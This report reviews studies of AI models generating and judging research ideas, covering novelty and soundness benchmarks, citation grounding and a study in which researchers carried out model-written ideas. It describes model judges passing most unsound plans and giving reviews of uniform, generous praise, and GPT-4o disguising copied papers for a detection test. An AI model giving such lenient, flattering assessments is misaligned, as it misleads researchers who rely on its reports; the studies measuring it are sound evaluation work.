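To find out where such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copy 89% of the time when it was given the source paper, 51% when it had to find the source with a literature search, and 1% when it had to rely on memory. GPT-4o scored 89%, 69% and 33% on the same three tests, perhaps helped by having written the disguised versions. Most failures therefore happened because the model didn't find the right paper. OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, each missed all 36 copies it was given.

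The proposals in the test were easy cases, each copied from a single paper. But the test included no original proposals, so it can't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag one as copied. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones with better search tools may detect more of the copying.

### How reliably model judges assess novelty

Researchers increasingly use AI models to judge whether generated ideas are new, both when comparing idea-generating systems and within the systems. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tests how far these judgments can be trusted. The study comes mainly from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

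Sternlicht and colleagues drew their test set from submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference. A model extracted the sentences in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with 47 of 50 of its readings. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its overall rating was in the top tenth of its area. A paper counted as less novel if the opposite was true on every point. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The researchers removed the results from the abstracts so that judges saw only the ideas.

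They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, given only the name of a research area, and assumed that each was less novel than the top paper it was paired with. A computer science professor checked 30 of these pairs, including 25 that a strong model judge had got wrong, without knowing which idea was which. The professor chose the human idea every time.

Using recent papers matters because a model may have memorized older ones. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports that newer models have memorized some of the papers in another novelty test. If a paper was in a judge's training data, the judge may rate its idea as familiar or draw on how people received it. All six judges in the main Ai2 experiment finished training before the ICLR submission deadline.

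The table shows how often each judge picked the more novel of two ideas, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would score 50%. The standard prompt defined novelty and warned against trivial combinations of known methods. The last two columns use shorter prompts. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. The other prompt only asked which idea was novel.

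| Judge | Two human ideas, standard prompt | Human and generated idea, standard prompt | Same pairs, reviewers mentioned | Same pairs, reviewers not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 57% | 66% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 72% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 88% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 67% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 81% | 95% | 46% |

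On human ideas, the judges were wrong 13% to 20% of the time, even though the pairs came from opposite extremes of the conference, and ordinary pairs would be harder to judge. The papers counted as novel were also among the highest rated, so a judge could do well by recognising general quality rather than novelty.

Five of the six judges did worse when a pair included a generated idea, and small changes in wording then had large effects. GPT-5.4's verdict on 56% of these pairs changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned reviewers. When two verdicts on the same pair differ, at least one must be wrong, even if the assumption that generated ideas are less novel is false. Mentioning reviewers may have helped partly because it hinted that one idea was a real submission. Surface style can't fully explain the changes, because they went in the same direction after Sternlicht and colleagues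 rewrote all the ideas in one format.

Wording also affects comparisons between idea-generating models. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, a new prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. It changed the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points, which could easily exceed the improvement reported for a new system.

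When Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five abstracts of related work per idea, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each gained 11 points on the pairs with generated ideas, but the other four judges showed no significant change. The abstracts also caused some mistakes. One judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but reversed its verdict after seeing one paper on each concept. Another had correctly dismissed an idea as a mixture of known parts, but called it novel when the five abstracts contained nothing quite like it.

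More elaborate searching did not solve this. The team tested two purpose-built judges that rate one idea at a time, The AI Scientist's judge and the Idea Novelty Checker described in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025). The Idea Novelty Checker searches by keyword and by passage, ranks the results by similarity to the idea, and compares the idea with the closest ones. The cheapest simple prompt beat both judges by 8 to 29 points on a 100-point accuracy measure and cost as little as one thirty-second as much.

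The test somewhat understated the value of searching because the team excluded papers from the six months before the deadline, to keep the judges from finding the submissions themselves. Machine learning moves fast, so the closest earlier work may well have appeared in those months, and the conference's reviewers could have read it.

A score can also change a lot depending on which papers the judge sees. Liu and colleagues scored novelty by how hard it would be to derive a proposal's main mechanism from earlier papers. Proposals from Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 68 out of 100 when compared with all literature, but 17 when compared with papers from the same field. All literature includes that field, so if the search is complete, a proposal should never look more novel when compared with all literature than when compared with that field alone. The judge probably saw fewer of the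 closest papers when it had more to search.

Human experts may also disagree with model judges about generated ideas in general. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while experts preferred the questions behind real papers.

### Whether a proposal builds on the field's literature

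A proposal can be accurate and original but draw on an unusual part of the literature. To look for this, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents only papers published through 2025. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six language models, with 11,566 papers that researchers published from January to August 2026. The study covers four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which learn to predict an environment) and automated research.

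Zhong and colleagues compared two documents' references by dividing the number of papers both cite by the number that at least one cites. If each cites 20 papers and they share eight, the score is 8/32, or 0.25. They matched each proposal with the most similar 2026 paper and each paper with the most similar proposal, then combined the two averages. Comparing the 2026 papers with one another this way gave scores of only 0.16 to 0.21, depending on the area, so even researchers in the same area cite quite different work. The agents' proposals averaged about 26% of the human score.

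Given a topic, four of the six models cited up to three times as diversely as the human authors, so narrow reading does not explain why they fell short. Some of that breadth may come from the topics, which the team took from the wider citation network. For machine learning systems, these topics included speech recognition and AI in healthcare. A long and varied reference list is therefore poor evidence that a proposal is well grounded.

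The agents did even worse on the ideas themselves, reaching 18% of the human level. A model judge compared proposals and papers on their contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gave more weight to the parts that human papers rarely share. The agents sometimes chose the same problems as human researchers but rarely the same solutions. For example, one 2026 paper concerned models made of many specialised parts, which run slowly when the next part they need isn't already in memory. The researchers retrained the model to reuse recently loaded parts. One agent identified the same problem but proposed predicting which parts to load, without changing the model.

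In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave models the earlier papers that had probably inspired a human paper and asked for a new idea. The models' ideas still covered a narrower range than the human ones, so giving a model the right literature is not enough to make it use that literature as researchers do.

### Why later papers are an imperfect standard

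The agent's solution to the memory problem might work as well as the published one. Zhong and colleagues make the same point about their measure as a whole, which records what researchers chose to do rather than what was worth doing. Those choices also depend on fashion, funding and equipment. Like other comparisons to later papers, the measure penalizes good ideas that nobody published and rewards matching a weak preprint.

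Their own results show that matching human ideas can be a poor measure of quality. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout wrote proposals that matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched very few and received the highest ratings.

The agents also never saw papers from spring 2026, which someone publishing that August could build on. The collection of papers has gaps too. When the team checked it against the reference lists of published surveys, it contained 89% of the relevant papers overall but only 79% in automated research.

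Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals without a matching paper were mostly weaker ideas, not good ones that the field had overlooked. They had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers from 2026, without telling the reviewers which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, proposals with a matching paper scored 15 points below the human papers on expected success, and proposals without one scored 26 points below. For feasibility, the gaps were 8 and 15 points.

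However, the reviewers could often tell the AI proposals from the human papers. They labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the human papers, and any prejudice against AI would have lowered the proposals' scores. They also read each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked, which would lead reviewers to expect success whatever the quality of the original idea. A fairer comparison would remove the results from the human abstracts, as Sternlicht and colleagues did, and then carry out some of the unmatched proposals.

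## Judging whether the planned experiment can test the hypothesis

A proposal can be new and affordable, with accurate citations, and still describe an experiment that can't answer its question. An unsound experiment costs as much to run as a sound one, so a laboratory would like to catch it before running it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether model judges can identify unsound experiments from the text of a plan, and compares them with human experts.

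### Turning reviewed papers back into proposals

The ICLR conference publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, and its reviewers score soundness separately on a four-point scale. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 and kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They labelled a paper sound if its average was 3 or higher and unsound if it was 2 or lower, and dropped those in between. This left 641 sound and 458 unsound papers, about 3% of the original pool. The labels are based on 4,391 reviews, about four per paper, according to their project page.

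One unsound paper proposed replacing a standard component of neural networks with the absolute value function, which turns negative numbers positive. This was supposed to make the network better at generating images, but the plan was to test this only on small pictures of handwritten digits and to judge the generated images by eye.

Real proposals are often harder to judge, because many fall in the middle range that the team dropped. The benchmark also contains only human work, and model-written plans may have different faults, such as the vague steps the Stanford reviewers complained about.

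Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the proposals by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, nearly in the paper's own words. It had to leave out the results and any hint of whether the hypothesis held. GPT-5.4 then split each extract into single claims, a search retrieved the most relevant passages of the paper, and a third model checked whether those passages supported each claim. The team kept a proposal if at least 70% of its claims were supported.

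This procedure catches invented details but not missing ones. If a paper described an important control and the extract left it out, every remaining claim would pass, and the plan would look weaker than it was. Two people also audited 60 proposals. About 8% of their checks for leaked results found a problem, and about 15% of their label checks found a label that was hard to defend.

### How much experts can see without the results

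The reviewers had read finished papers. A reviewer may think better of an experiment's design if the method worked and worse of it if the result was disappointing. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes a trial at the journal *BMC Psychology* in which reviewers judge a study's rationale and methods before seeing its results, to address this bias.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar check. Twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one expert per proposal. The published percentages imply these counts:

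| | Expert: sound | Expert: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: sound | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| Reviewers: unsound | 17 | 191 | 208 |

The experts agreed with the reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals (79.5%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the confident TASTE raters after discussion. Leaving out the middling papers probably accounts for some of the difference.

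The experts rejected 191 of the 208 plans (92%) that reviewers had found unsound, so most of these plans looked unsound even without the results. If disappointing results had often lowered reviewers' scores for good designs, the experts should have approved many more of these plans.

The experts also rejected 42% of the plans that reviewers had found sound. Good results may have made the reviewers too generous, the extracts may have lacked important details, or the experts may have been stricter. Because only one expert judged each proposal, we can't tell how many of these rejections a second expert would have agreed with.

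### Twelve model judges

The model judges read the same hypotheses and plans, wrote a justification and chose "high" or "low". The standard prompt described a high-rated plan as one with a clear hypothesis, proper controls, appropriate baselines and suitable measures. The strict prompt instructed the model to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear, and to penalise missing details. The table gives the percentage of proposals that each judge passed, for six of the twelve models and for the average of all twelve.

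| Judge | Unsound, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Unsound, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0 | 99.4 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 98.9 | 12.9 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 96.1 | 10.9 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 97.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 5.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of 12 | 74.0 | 91.8 | 19.9 | 36.2 |

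Under the standard prompt, the average model judge passed 74.0% of the unsound proposals. Mistakes in the reviewers' labels can't explain most of these passes, because the judges also passed 64.8% of the proposals that the experts called unsound, and 63.3% of the 191 that both experts and reviewers called unsound.

The strict prompt cut the false passes to 19.9%, but the judges then passed only 36.2% of the sound proposals. A useful judge passes sound proposals much more often than unsound ones. The gap between the two rates was 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so on average the stricter wording made the models reject more proposals of both kinds without making them better at telling the two apart. The effect varied widely between models. The gap grew from 25 to 39 points for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.4, which had the largest gap under the standard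 prompt (also 39 points), rejected every proposal under the strict one. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

The experts' gap was 50 points on their 327 proposals. A rule that passed only the longer proposals had a gap of 22 points, wider than the average model's. Ho and colleagues chose the length cutoff using the same labels, which makes the rule look better than it is, but a judge that reads the plan should still easily beat a word count.

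Some of these papers, or their public reviews, may have been in the models' training data. Training on critical reviews of a paper should make a judge less likely to pass it, so this is unlikely to explain the leniency. Models trained before the 2026 submissions appeared passed 77% of the unsound proposals from that year, slightly more than the rate in the full set.

The leniency also does not seem to come mainly from training models to be agreeable. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rejected 19.0% of unsound proposals before it was trained to follow instructions and 19.2% after. Larger models were not consistently stricter. The smallest Qwen3.5 model rejected 31% of the unsound proposals, more than a model about seventeen times its size.

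### Why flawed plans pass

The judges do detect gross errors. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, as if a plan to improve speech recognition were to be tested on medical images. GPT-5.4 passed 77% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions.

Ordinary flaws are harder to notice, and sometimes a judge notices one and passes the plan anyway. One paper proposed training a speech system on both sound and video but running it on only one of them. Part of the hypothesis was that this would take less computation than using both, but the extracted plan didn't include any measure of speed, memory use or computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and still rated the plan high. Claude Opus 4.6 also noticed it, but suggested that the plan might include these measurements implicitly.

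Another proposal was to train a small language model on data from the same tasks used to test it, then compare it with larger models that had not had this training. The conference's reviewers considered the comparison unfair. GPT-5.4 also raised concerns about fairness, but gave more weight to the overall design, including its baselines and standard measures, and judged the plan closer to "high" than "low".

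Ho and colleagues suggest that models may take "high" to mean only that a plan has no fundamental flaw. If so, some of the leniency is a disagreement about how good a plan must be to rate "high", and describing the two categories better might reduce it. The lack of a middle category may also matter. A judge with serious but not fatal doubts could mention them in its justification or report lower confidence, but it still had to choose "high" or "low".

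Access to the literature helped little. The team ran 350 proposals through ScholarEval, which searches for evidence on whether a plan's methods have worked before. ScholarEval scores each method from 0 to 10, so the team averaged the scores for each proposal and tried several pass marks. Every proposal passed at a mark of 6, while 66% of the unsound proposals and 73% of the sound ones passed at a mark of 8.

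Ho and colleagues consider this a modest improvement over prompting a model directly, based on a measure that rewards balance between the two kinds of error. But a seven-point gap could be due to chance in a sample this size. On the same proposals, the strict prompt passed 10% of the unsound plans and 26% of the sound ones, a gap of 16 points. ScholarEval may also be poorly suited to this task, because a method's past success is weak evidence that a particular experiment is sound.

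### Smaller flaws and newer models

Newer models have since superseded the twelve judges, and Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested some of them on smaller flaws in *Tampered ML*. They took experiments from prominent machine-learning papers and had a model insert one methodological flaw into each. Half of the edits changed at most 2% of the text. In the most common kind of flaw, a second factor changes along with the one under study. For example, an edited version of the quote-first answering plan might use a stronger model for the quoting condition, so that a better result could come from either the quoting or the model.

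Judges got credit only if they picked the sounder of the two versions in both orders of presentation, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with about 43% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in SoundnessBench. The team had removed pairs that several models found easy, so the scores understate how well models would do on a typical pair. Human validators estimated that only 86% of the pairs contained a real and consequential flaw, so even a perfect judge might not reach 100%.

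The order in which a judge read the two versions of a plan could reverse its reasoning as well as its choice. One edited plan left failed cases out of a win rate. A model called the exclusion a red flag when it read the original first, but praised it when it read the edited version first. Other judges accepted a flaw because the plan disclosed it or because it was common practice.

A laboratory screening proposals usually has no corrected version to compare them with. When judges scored each version separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original a higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right about 86% of the time when it saw both versions together.

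Two models did better on the harder pairs when told that one version contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was. In practice nobody knows beforehand whether a plan is flawed, and telling a judge that it is could cause the same false rejections as the strict prompt. Giving the judges separate critiques of each version, sorted by severity, also helped, particularly with Claude Opus 4.7. This remedy is more practical because it does not involve telling the judges that either version was altered.

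These results suggest that newer models are better at recognising small flaws. They don't show whether the models have become less lenient, because the models only had to rank one version above the other, and a model could rank every pair correctly and still pass both versions.

### Leniency in reviews of finished papers

Model judges often approve too readily even when they can see the results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compared two models' scores with those of human reviewers. The human averages rose from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. When the models read only the text, their averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

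The written comments can be just as generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, but in only 44 of 192 human reviews.

Human involvement seems to reduce the problem. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences. In reviews written entirely by models, scores differed little between strong and weak papers. Reviewers who used a model's help were much less lenient than models alone, though they still scored human-written ICLR papers about a quarter of a point higher than unaided reviewers did.

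Leniency also varies between companies' models. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that Gemini gave some rejected papers fairly high ratings, while the OpenAI and Claude models were closer to human reviewers on rejected papers. Human reviewers also brought up computing costs more often than the models did, and the judges excused this kind of gap in the speech proposal.

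The correlations that Liu and colleagues found between model judges' and experts' scores can't show whether the model judges are too lenient, because adding two points to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. If a model judge did score every proposal two points too high, a laboratory that runs everything above a fixed score would run many more weak proposals.

### A filter for 100 proposals

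If a laboratory had 100 proposals, half of them sound, the average judge with the standard prompt would pass about 46 of the 50 sound proposals (91.8%) and 37 of the 50 unsound ones (74.0%). The laboratory would then run every proposal that passed. The table applies the same calculation to other filters, using the experts' pass rates from their 327 proposals.

| Filter | Sound passed | Unsound passed | Total passed | Share sound |
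|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Average model, standard prompt | 46 | 37 | 83 | 55% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 18 | 10 | 28 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 37 | 18 | 55 | 68% |
| One human expert | 29 | 4 | 33 | 88% |

The average model with the standard prompt is barely better than no filter. The strict prompt raises the share of sound experiments by about ten percentage points but rejects 28 more of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt achieves a higher share of sound experiments than the average strict judge and rejects fewer sound proposals, so a laboratory may gain more from choosing a better judge than from making an average one stricter.

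Whether the strict or the standard prompt is better depends on what an experiment costs. If a sound experiment is worth $1,000 to the laboratory and an unsound one is worth nothing, the net gain from all 100 proposals is roughly as follows:

| Cost per experiment | No filter | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $40,000 | $37,600 | $15,300 |
| $400 | $10,000 | $12,700 | $6,900 |
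| $600 | −$10,000 | −$3,800 | $1,300 |

Below about $240 per experiment, the laboratory does best to run every proposal, because losing four sound proposals costs more than running 13 unsound ones. The standard prompt is best from about $240 to $510, and the strict prompt from about $510 to $650. Above that, even the strict prompt passes too many unsound proposals to pay for itself. If an unsound experiment could also mislead people into building on a false result, the strict prompt would become worthwhile at a lower cost per experiment.

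The balance also depends on how many proposals are sound to begin with. If only ten of the 100 were sound, the standard prompt would pass about 76, 12% of them sound, and the strict prompt about 22, 17% of them sound. The strict filter would then pay for itself only if an experiment cost less than about $170. Before deciding how strict the filter should be, a laboratory could estimate its own share of sound proposals by having experts read a random sample.

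## When 43 researchers carried out the ideas

For their execution study, which appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference, Si and colleagues paid other researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had rated in 2024. New reviewers then scored the results on a similar form, so every idea has scores from before and after it was carried out.

### How the study worked

The team recruited 66 researchers to carry out the ideas, and 43 finished. Each chose topics from the original seven and received a randomly assigned, anonymous idea on one of them. Of the finished projects, 24 were based on model ideas and 19 on human ideas.

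Executors had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent an average of 103 hours each. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and could keep the project and publish it later. At these rates, executors and reviewers together cost about $120,000, excluding computing costs, which helps explain why earlier teams had carried out only one or two model-generated ideas at a time.

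The executors could change details of the experiment but not substantially change the method. With quote-first answering, for example, an executor could have switched to a better dataset but not replaced the quoting step with a search engine. Executors listed every change they wanted, and the team checked the lists.

Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, without being told where the ideas came from. They scored novelty, excitement, soundness, effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. They also rated how faithfully each paper followed an outline of the original idea. These ratings averaged 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for model ideas, where 6 means "reasonably faithful". Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both groups.

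### Scores before and after

The table counts each idea once. The first effectiveness score is a forecast, and the second is a judgment of the actual results.

| Score | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
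| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Reviewers' forecasts were about right on average for the human ideas but almost two points too high for the model ideas. A score of 4.13 falls between 3 ("mostly ineffective", or roughly level with existing methods) and 5 ("mixed results"). All four scores fell significantly more for the model ideas than for the human ideas.

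The human ideas may have ended up better, but this is less certain. When Si and colleagues treated each review as a data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall, though not on novelty. When they counted each idea once, no difference was significant. The second analysis is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent. The first analysis also used one-sided tests for a human lead, which reach significance more easily. One-sided tests would not have made the second analysis significant, since its lowest p-value was 0.175, which halves to about 0.09.

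The model ideas' overall score fell 1.35 points more than the human ideas' score. This difference is the sum of the model ideas' lead before the ideas were carried out (0.79) and the human ideas' lead afterward (0.56), so more than half of it comes from the first round of ratings. The study gives good evidence that the model ideas lost their advantage, but only weak evidence that the human ideas overtook them.

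### Did the first scores predict the later ones?

The average score can fall while the ranking of the ideas stays the same. A laboratory could then still use the ratings to pick the best ideas, even if they were all too high. To check whether the ranking held, Si and colleagues correlated the scores from the two rounds within each group. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published correlations and the number of ideas.

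| Score | Model ideas (24) | 95% interval | Human ideas (19) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.42 to 0.39 | −0.08 | −0.52 to 0.38 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | −0.64 to 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.27 to 0.60 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | −0.25 to 0.54 | 0.02 | −0.44 to 0.47 |
| Overall | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.32 to 0.57 |

The intervals are wide because the groups are small. The usual calculation first converts a correlation r to a quantity whose error is easier to describe:

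z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3)

For 24 ideas, the standard error of z is 0.22. If the true correlation were zero, 95% of samples would give a z within 0.43 of zero, or a correlation between −0.40 and 0.40. For 19 ideas, the range is −0.45 to 0.45. All eight correlations in the table fall inside these ranges, including the −0.32 for excitement, which, if real, would mean that the most exciting model ideas tended to disappoint most.

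Combining the two groups gives a weighted average correlation of 0.02 for the overall score, with a slightly narrower interval, from −0.30 to 0.33. With noisy ratings from two raters per proposal, a strong true correlation of 0.6 can appear as only 0.29, which is near the top of the interval but still inside it. The ratings may therefore have some predictive value, but 43 projects are too few to detect it.

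Individual projects moved in both directions. Si and colleagues published a random selection of projects in full, including these seven:

| Idea | Writer | Effectiveness, before and after | Overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use several models to hide dangerous knowledge | Human | 4.0, 7.0 | 4.5, 5.3 |
| Ask in several languages and decline to answer if the replies differ | Human | 5.0, 5.8 | 6.5, 4.0 |
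| Reuse solved sub-problems in mathematics | Human | 3.0, 2.6 | 4.0, 3.0 |
| Drop irrelevant text while summarising | Model | 5.0, 4.8 | 6.0, 5.0 |
| Imagine possible attacks before answering | Model | 5.0, 6.5 | 5.0, 4.8 |
| Use analogies to reduce bias | Model | 6.0, 4.5 | 6.0, 4.0 |
| Map a model's confidence across related questions | Model | 5.0, 2.3 | 5.3, 2.3 |

The idea about dangerous knowledge had the second-lowest overall score of the seven before researchers carried them out and the highest afterwards. It uses one model to spot questions on a forbidden topic and another to deflect them. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, accuracy fell from 48–71% to 25–27%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%.

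### From proposal to final review

Language models often rely on stereotypes. The idea about analogies, called Conceptual Pivot Prompting, is to show the model an analogy from an unrelated field before it answers, such as different trees playing different roles in a forest. The hypothesis is that this makes the model less likely to rely on a stereotype.

The proposal's test case describes Sarah, who is 35, loves working with children and has a degree in education. With an ordinary prompt, the model is expected to guess that she is a teacher, and after an analogy about a coral reef, to add possibilities such as child psychologist and museum curator. But teacher is a sensible guess from that description, so the second answer is vaguer but not clearly less biased. A careful rater could have noticed this before anyone ran the experiment.

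The first reviewers gave the idea 8.3 for feasibility, 6.3 for excitement, and 6.0 each for novelty, expected effectiveness and overall quality. One reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and wrote that good results would make a solid paper for any conference, but that there might be no paper if the method failed.

The executor tested five OpenAI models on 1,000 items from each of two datasets. In the first, the model predicts a person's occupation from a short biography, and the bias measure compares its choices for men and women. In the second, it picks the most likely next sentence from a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an irrelevant sentence. An ideal model would avoid the irrelevant sentences and choose the other two kinds equally often. The executor used 14 analogies, but seven were about age, which is not a main focus of either dataset.

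On the occupation task, a single analogy barely changed accuracy. Every model had at least one analogy that reduced bias, but with 14 attempts this could easily happen by chance. Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, improved with all of them, and the others became more biased with some. Results were better on the sentence task, where several analogies helped every model. But when the executor put more analogies into one prompt, GPT-4o went past the even split and began to favour anti-stereotypes.

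The final reviewers gave the project 6.8 for soundness, well above the 4.73 average for model ideas, but only 4.5 for effectiveness and 4.0 overall. The early feasibility score had been reasonable, since the executor completed the work and reviewers thought it was done well. But the method didn't work reliably, and the overall score fell from marginal acceptance to rejection.

### Why the model's ideas fell further

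One possible explanation is that executors weakened the model's plans by replacing human evaluation with automatic scoring, which they did for six model ideas but none of the human ideas. In one case, a first-round reviewer had said that the planned analysis with native speakers "could be a major contribution of this work". After the change, a reviewer complained that it was hard to tell without manual evaluation whether the outputs had improved.

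This can't explain much of the overall pattern. When Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the average drop in the model ideas' overall score grew slightly, from 1.98 to 2.01 points, which implies that the six dropped by about 1.88 points on average.

The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, but the kinds of change differed. They changed the measures 13 times across the 24 AI ideas and five times across the 19 human ideas. They filled in missing prompts seven times for the AI ideas and 13 times for the human ideas. A missing prompt is usually easy to write, but an unsuitable measure can prevent the experiment from testing its hypothesis.

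Another explanation is that first-round reviewers assumed the methods would work. Some wrote that an idea would be publishable if the experiments succeeded, then scored it roughly as if they would. Final reviewers could see the results. They also paid more attention to missing comparisons, poor measures and computing costs, which first-round reviewers had rarely mentioned.

Both changes probably lowered scores for human and model ideas alike. The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 even though their novelty, excitement and effectiveness scores barely moved, which suggests that reviewers hold finished papers to a stricter standard. The model ideas' overall score fell by 1.35 points more than that, and the stricter standard doesn't explain the difference. Reviewers' forecasts for human ideas were accurate on average, so they probably didn't just assume that every method would work.

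The model's proposals probably looked more promising than they were. Their confident descriptions of new mechanisms may have raised expectations, and first-round reviewers had no results to check them against. Final reviewers' soundness scores fit this explanation, with 4.73 for model ideas and 5.38 for human ideas, although code quality was the same. But soundness covers the execution as well as the plan, so the gap doesn't prove the explanation.

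The fall in the AI ideas' novelty score is harder to explain, because carrying out a method doesn't make it less original. The final reviewers could count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, five months past the first reviewers' cutoff, but the same was true for human ideas, and their novelty score didn't change. Reviewers may have marked disappointing projects down on everything, since changes in novelty scores correlated at 0.81 with changes in overall scores. They may also have seen from the experiments that a method with an unfamiliar name behaved much like a familiar one.

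### Could chance or the executors explain the fall?

The team assigned ideas at random within topics, without regard to their scores. If it had carried out only the top-rated ideas, their scores would have fallen even if the ideas were as good as they looked. High scores tend to fall when measured again because some of them were partly luck, an effect called regression to the mean.

Even a random draw can pick ideas that were rated too highly by chance. The 24 model ideas had averaged 5.38 overall in the first round, compared with 4.85 for the full set that the model had ranked in 2024. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.60, compared with 4.68 for all human ideas. If both differences were due to chance and disappeared in the second round, they would account for about 0.6 points of the model ideas' extra 1.35-point fall. The true share is probably smaller, because the 2024 pool also included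 a hand-picked set of model ideas with a higher average. Regression to the mean may therefore explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

A model or a person had also picked the model ideas from a large pool because they looked good on paper. If the reviewers liked the same superficial features as whoever picked the ideas, they would have scored the model ideas in particular too high. This problem would come from choosing ideas by appearance, so any laboratory that generates thousands of ideas and keeps the most attractive ones would face it too.

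The human ideas did not obviously get more skilled executors. The median executor of a model idea had 11 papers and 118 citations, while the median executor of a human idea had five papers and 36 citations. Executors of model ideas were also slightly more familiar with their topics. However, they worked for 94 hours on average, 19 fewer than executors of human ideas. They may have tried less hard, or their projects may have needed less work, especially without the human evaluations. Scores for code quality and faithfulness were similar, so any difference in effort was probably small.

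Only one researcher carried out each idea. Giving some ideas to two researchers would show how much the result depends on who carries them out, and would help explain the weak correlations.

The blinding may not have been perfect either. Among the papers published with the study, one states in its acknowledgements that an AI system generated the idea, and another thanks the researcher who contributed it. If reviewers saw these versions, they knew the source of at least two ideas. The overall score for the first paper, on mapping confidence, fell by three points. However, its method did little better than simpler ones on most measures, which could explain the low score without any prejudice.

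### What happened to feasibility

The final review form had no feasibility score, so the study can't directly check the feasibility ratings from 2024. The best evidence of feasibility is whether the executors finished their projects. One executor found an idea so vague that carrying it out would have meant inventing part of the method. The team stopped that project and left it out of the analysis.

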